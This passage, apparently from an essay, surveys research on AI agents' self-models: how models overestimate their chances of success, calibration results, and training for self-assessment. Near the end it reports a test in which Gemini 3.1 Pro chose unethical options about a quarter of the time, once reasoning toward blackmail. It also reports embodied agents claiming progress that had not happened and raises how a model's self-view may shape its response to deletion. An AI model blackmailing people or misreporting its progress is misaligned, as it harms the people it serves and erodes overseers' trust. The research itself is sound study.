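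Every model overestimated its chance of success. Its decisions were approximately rational given its estimates, but the estimates were too high, so it accepted work it could not do. For example, a model might earn a dollar if it succeeds and lose a dollar if it fails. If it estimates its chance of success at 70%, it expects to gain 40 cents and accepts, but if its real chance is 30%, it loses 40 cents on average. Better reasoning about the offer would not correct this error, because the fault is in the self-model.

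Some models improved as failures accumulated in their context. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept about half the offers, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many as before and made almost nothing. Sonnet hardly got better at telling possible tasks from impossible ones, but a model can earn more just by lowering all its estimates. Suppose a model estimates a 90% chance of success on tasks that it completes 70% of the time, and 60% on equally common tasks that it completes 30% of the time. It accepts both kinds and breaks even. If it subtracted 20 points from every estimate, it would accept only the first kind and earn 20 cents per offer.

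The errors persist in longer work. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 difficult programming tasks. Separate agents running on the same models estimated the chance of success before, during and after each attempt. The estimates they made after reviewing the finished work were, on average, far too high.

| Model | Average estimate after the attempt | Actual success |
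|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

For all three models, estimates made before the attempt separated successes from failures slightly better than estimates made after seeing the finished work, though the differences were too small to be conclusive. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, but it fell slightly more on tasks that succeeded than on those that failed. Telling the reviewers to look for bugs reduced overconfidence by up to 15 points.

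*Blind Spots* (2026) found a similar pattern in command-line tasks. GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 points, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B overestimated its own by 38. On a harder set of tasks, the models' predictions fell by less than their success rates. *Last Step Matters* (2026) found that signs of uncertainty partway through long research tasks were of limited use for predicting failure, which makes it hard to know when to step in.

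In household tasks, the errors are partly failures to observe the world. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EmbodiedMonitor*, put eight models in control of a simulated body and sometimes made an action fail or moved an object. The models often reported progress when nothing had changed and missed setbacks, such as dropping a key they were meant to put on a table. A model that thinks it is still holding the key is wrong about the key as well as about itself. The models' forecasts of the final result became more accurate as they worked, but they increasingly overestimated how much they had already done.

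The programming tests are similarly ambiguous, because a model could predict its own performance fairly well just by knowing which tasks are hard for everybody. A better test of self-knowledge would compare the model's predictions about itself with another model's predictions about it. The source of a good estimate makes little difference to a planner, but it matters to a builder deciding whether to add a self-model or a better model of the task.

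Training can improve a model's estimates of its own abilities. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, had each model attempt questions five times to see which ones it could answer. They then trained it to decide, before answering, whether to solve a question or pass it to a stronger system. But when they trained a model to copy the correct decisions, it often lost much of its ability to solve problems. On mathematics, models trained this way kept only about a third of their original performance on average. Some still predicted the abilities they had before the training.

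Reinforcement learning, which rewarded a model for each correct decision, worked better. It raised the quality of the model Qwen3-4B's decisions on mathematics from 0.51 to 0.80, on a scale where 1 is perfect and both kinds of mistake count, without reducing its ability to solve problems. The gains were smaller in science, but the trained models made better choices about when to use the stronger system. This is good evidence that a more accurate self-model can help a planner. The benefit depends on having a choice, because an agent that must attempt every task with fixed resources gains nothing from knowing that it will fail.

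### Will capable agents acquire a self?

There are two arguments that agents will develop a self-model even if nobody trains them to have one. One, from the essay on whether robust agency requires a self, starts from living things and companies. Real environments change and contain opponents, so an agent has to keep adapting. Thinking takes time and energy, and the agent has to use them where they matter, which requires some "I" whose time and energy they are. Cells form a body and workers form a firm because coordination takes fewer resources inside a boundary. For the same reason, the parts of an artificial mind should form a self that keeps itself distinct from its surroundings, and agents that fail to do this will not last.

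But a system can maintain a boundary without representing it. The essay's example, a bacterium, keeps its internal chemistry steady without a nervous system. The argument also depends on the agent having to look after itself. When a programming agent wastes an hour, its user bears the loss, and when it crashes, other software restarts it from a saved context. Engineers do most of the maintenance that the essay attributes to a self.

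*A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* gives a different reason: anyone who deals with other minds has to predict what those minds expect. For example, a chess player who leaves a piece undefended and sees the opponent miss it makes the next move quickly to avoid drawing attention to the mistake. This requires a model of how the player looks to the opponent. Training rewards language models for satisfying people, so they too should learn what people expect of them, and eventually learn to predict their own actions.

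On this view, an action is a kind of belief that becomes true because the agent holds it. If a model predicts that it will open a file, its software opens the file. A goal is a result that the agent believes to be both likely and dependent on its actions. The essay notes that this definition doesn't yet cover ambitions that seem unlikely at first, such as winning an Olympic medal.

Its main evidence comes from Gemini 3.1 Pro. In tests that gave it a chance to behave unethically, the model often recognised that the situation was artificial. It still chose the unethical option about a quarter of the time, in one case after reasoning that blackmail fitted the scenario. This suggests that what the model thinks a situation calls for affects its choices. It is weaker evidence that the model has a stable self-model, since a system that plays whatever part the scenario suggests could make the same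 choices without one.

The performance of existing agents counts against the strongest form of both arguments. Kaddour and colleagues cite a finding that the length of tasks agents can complete had doubled every seven months for six years, and the pace has increased since. Yet models that can do this work endorse contradictory accounts of what they are and misjudge their chances of success. Evidently an agent can complete long tasks without a settled view of what it is or an accurate estimate of its own ability, at least while engineers supply the context and someone else checks the results.

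A weaker form of the arguments still holds. Rollback gives an agent a reason to represent its own situation, and offers of work give it a reason to represent its abilities. Ordinary training seems to have rewarded models too little for knowing their abilities, because they learned much more about them when Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues rewarded that knowledge directly. Training may not penalize an agent for a wrong view about whether "I" means the weights or the persona, and that view may then determine what the agent does when somebody offers to copy or delete it.
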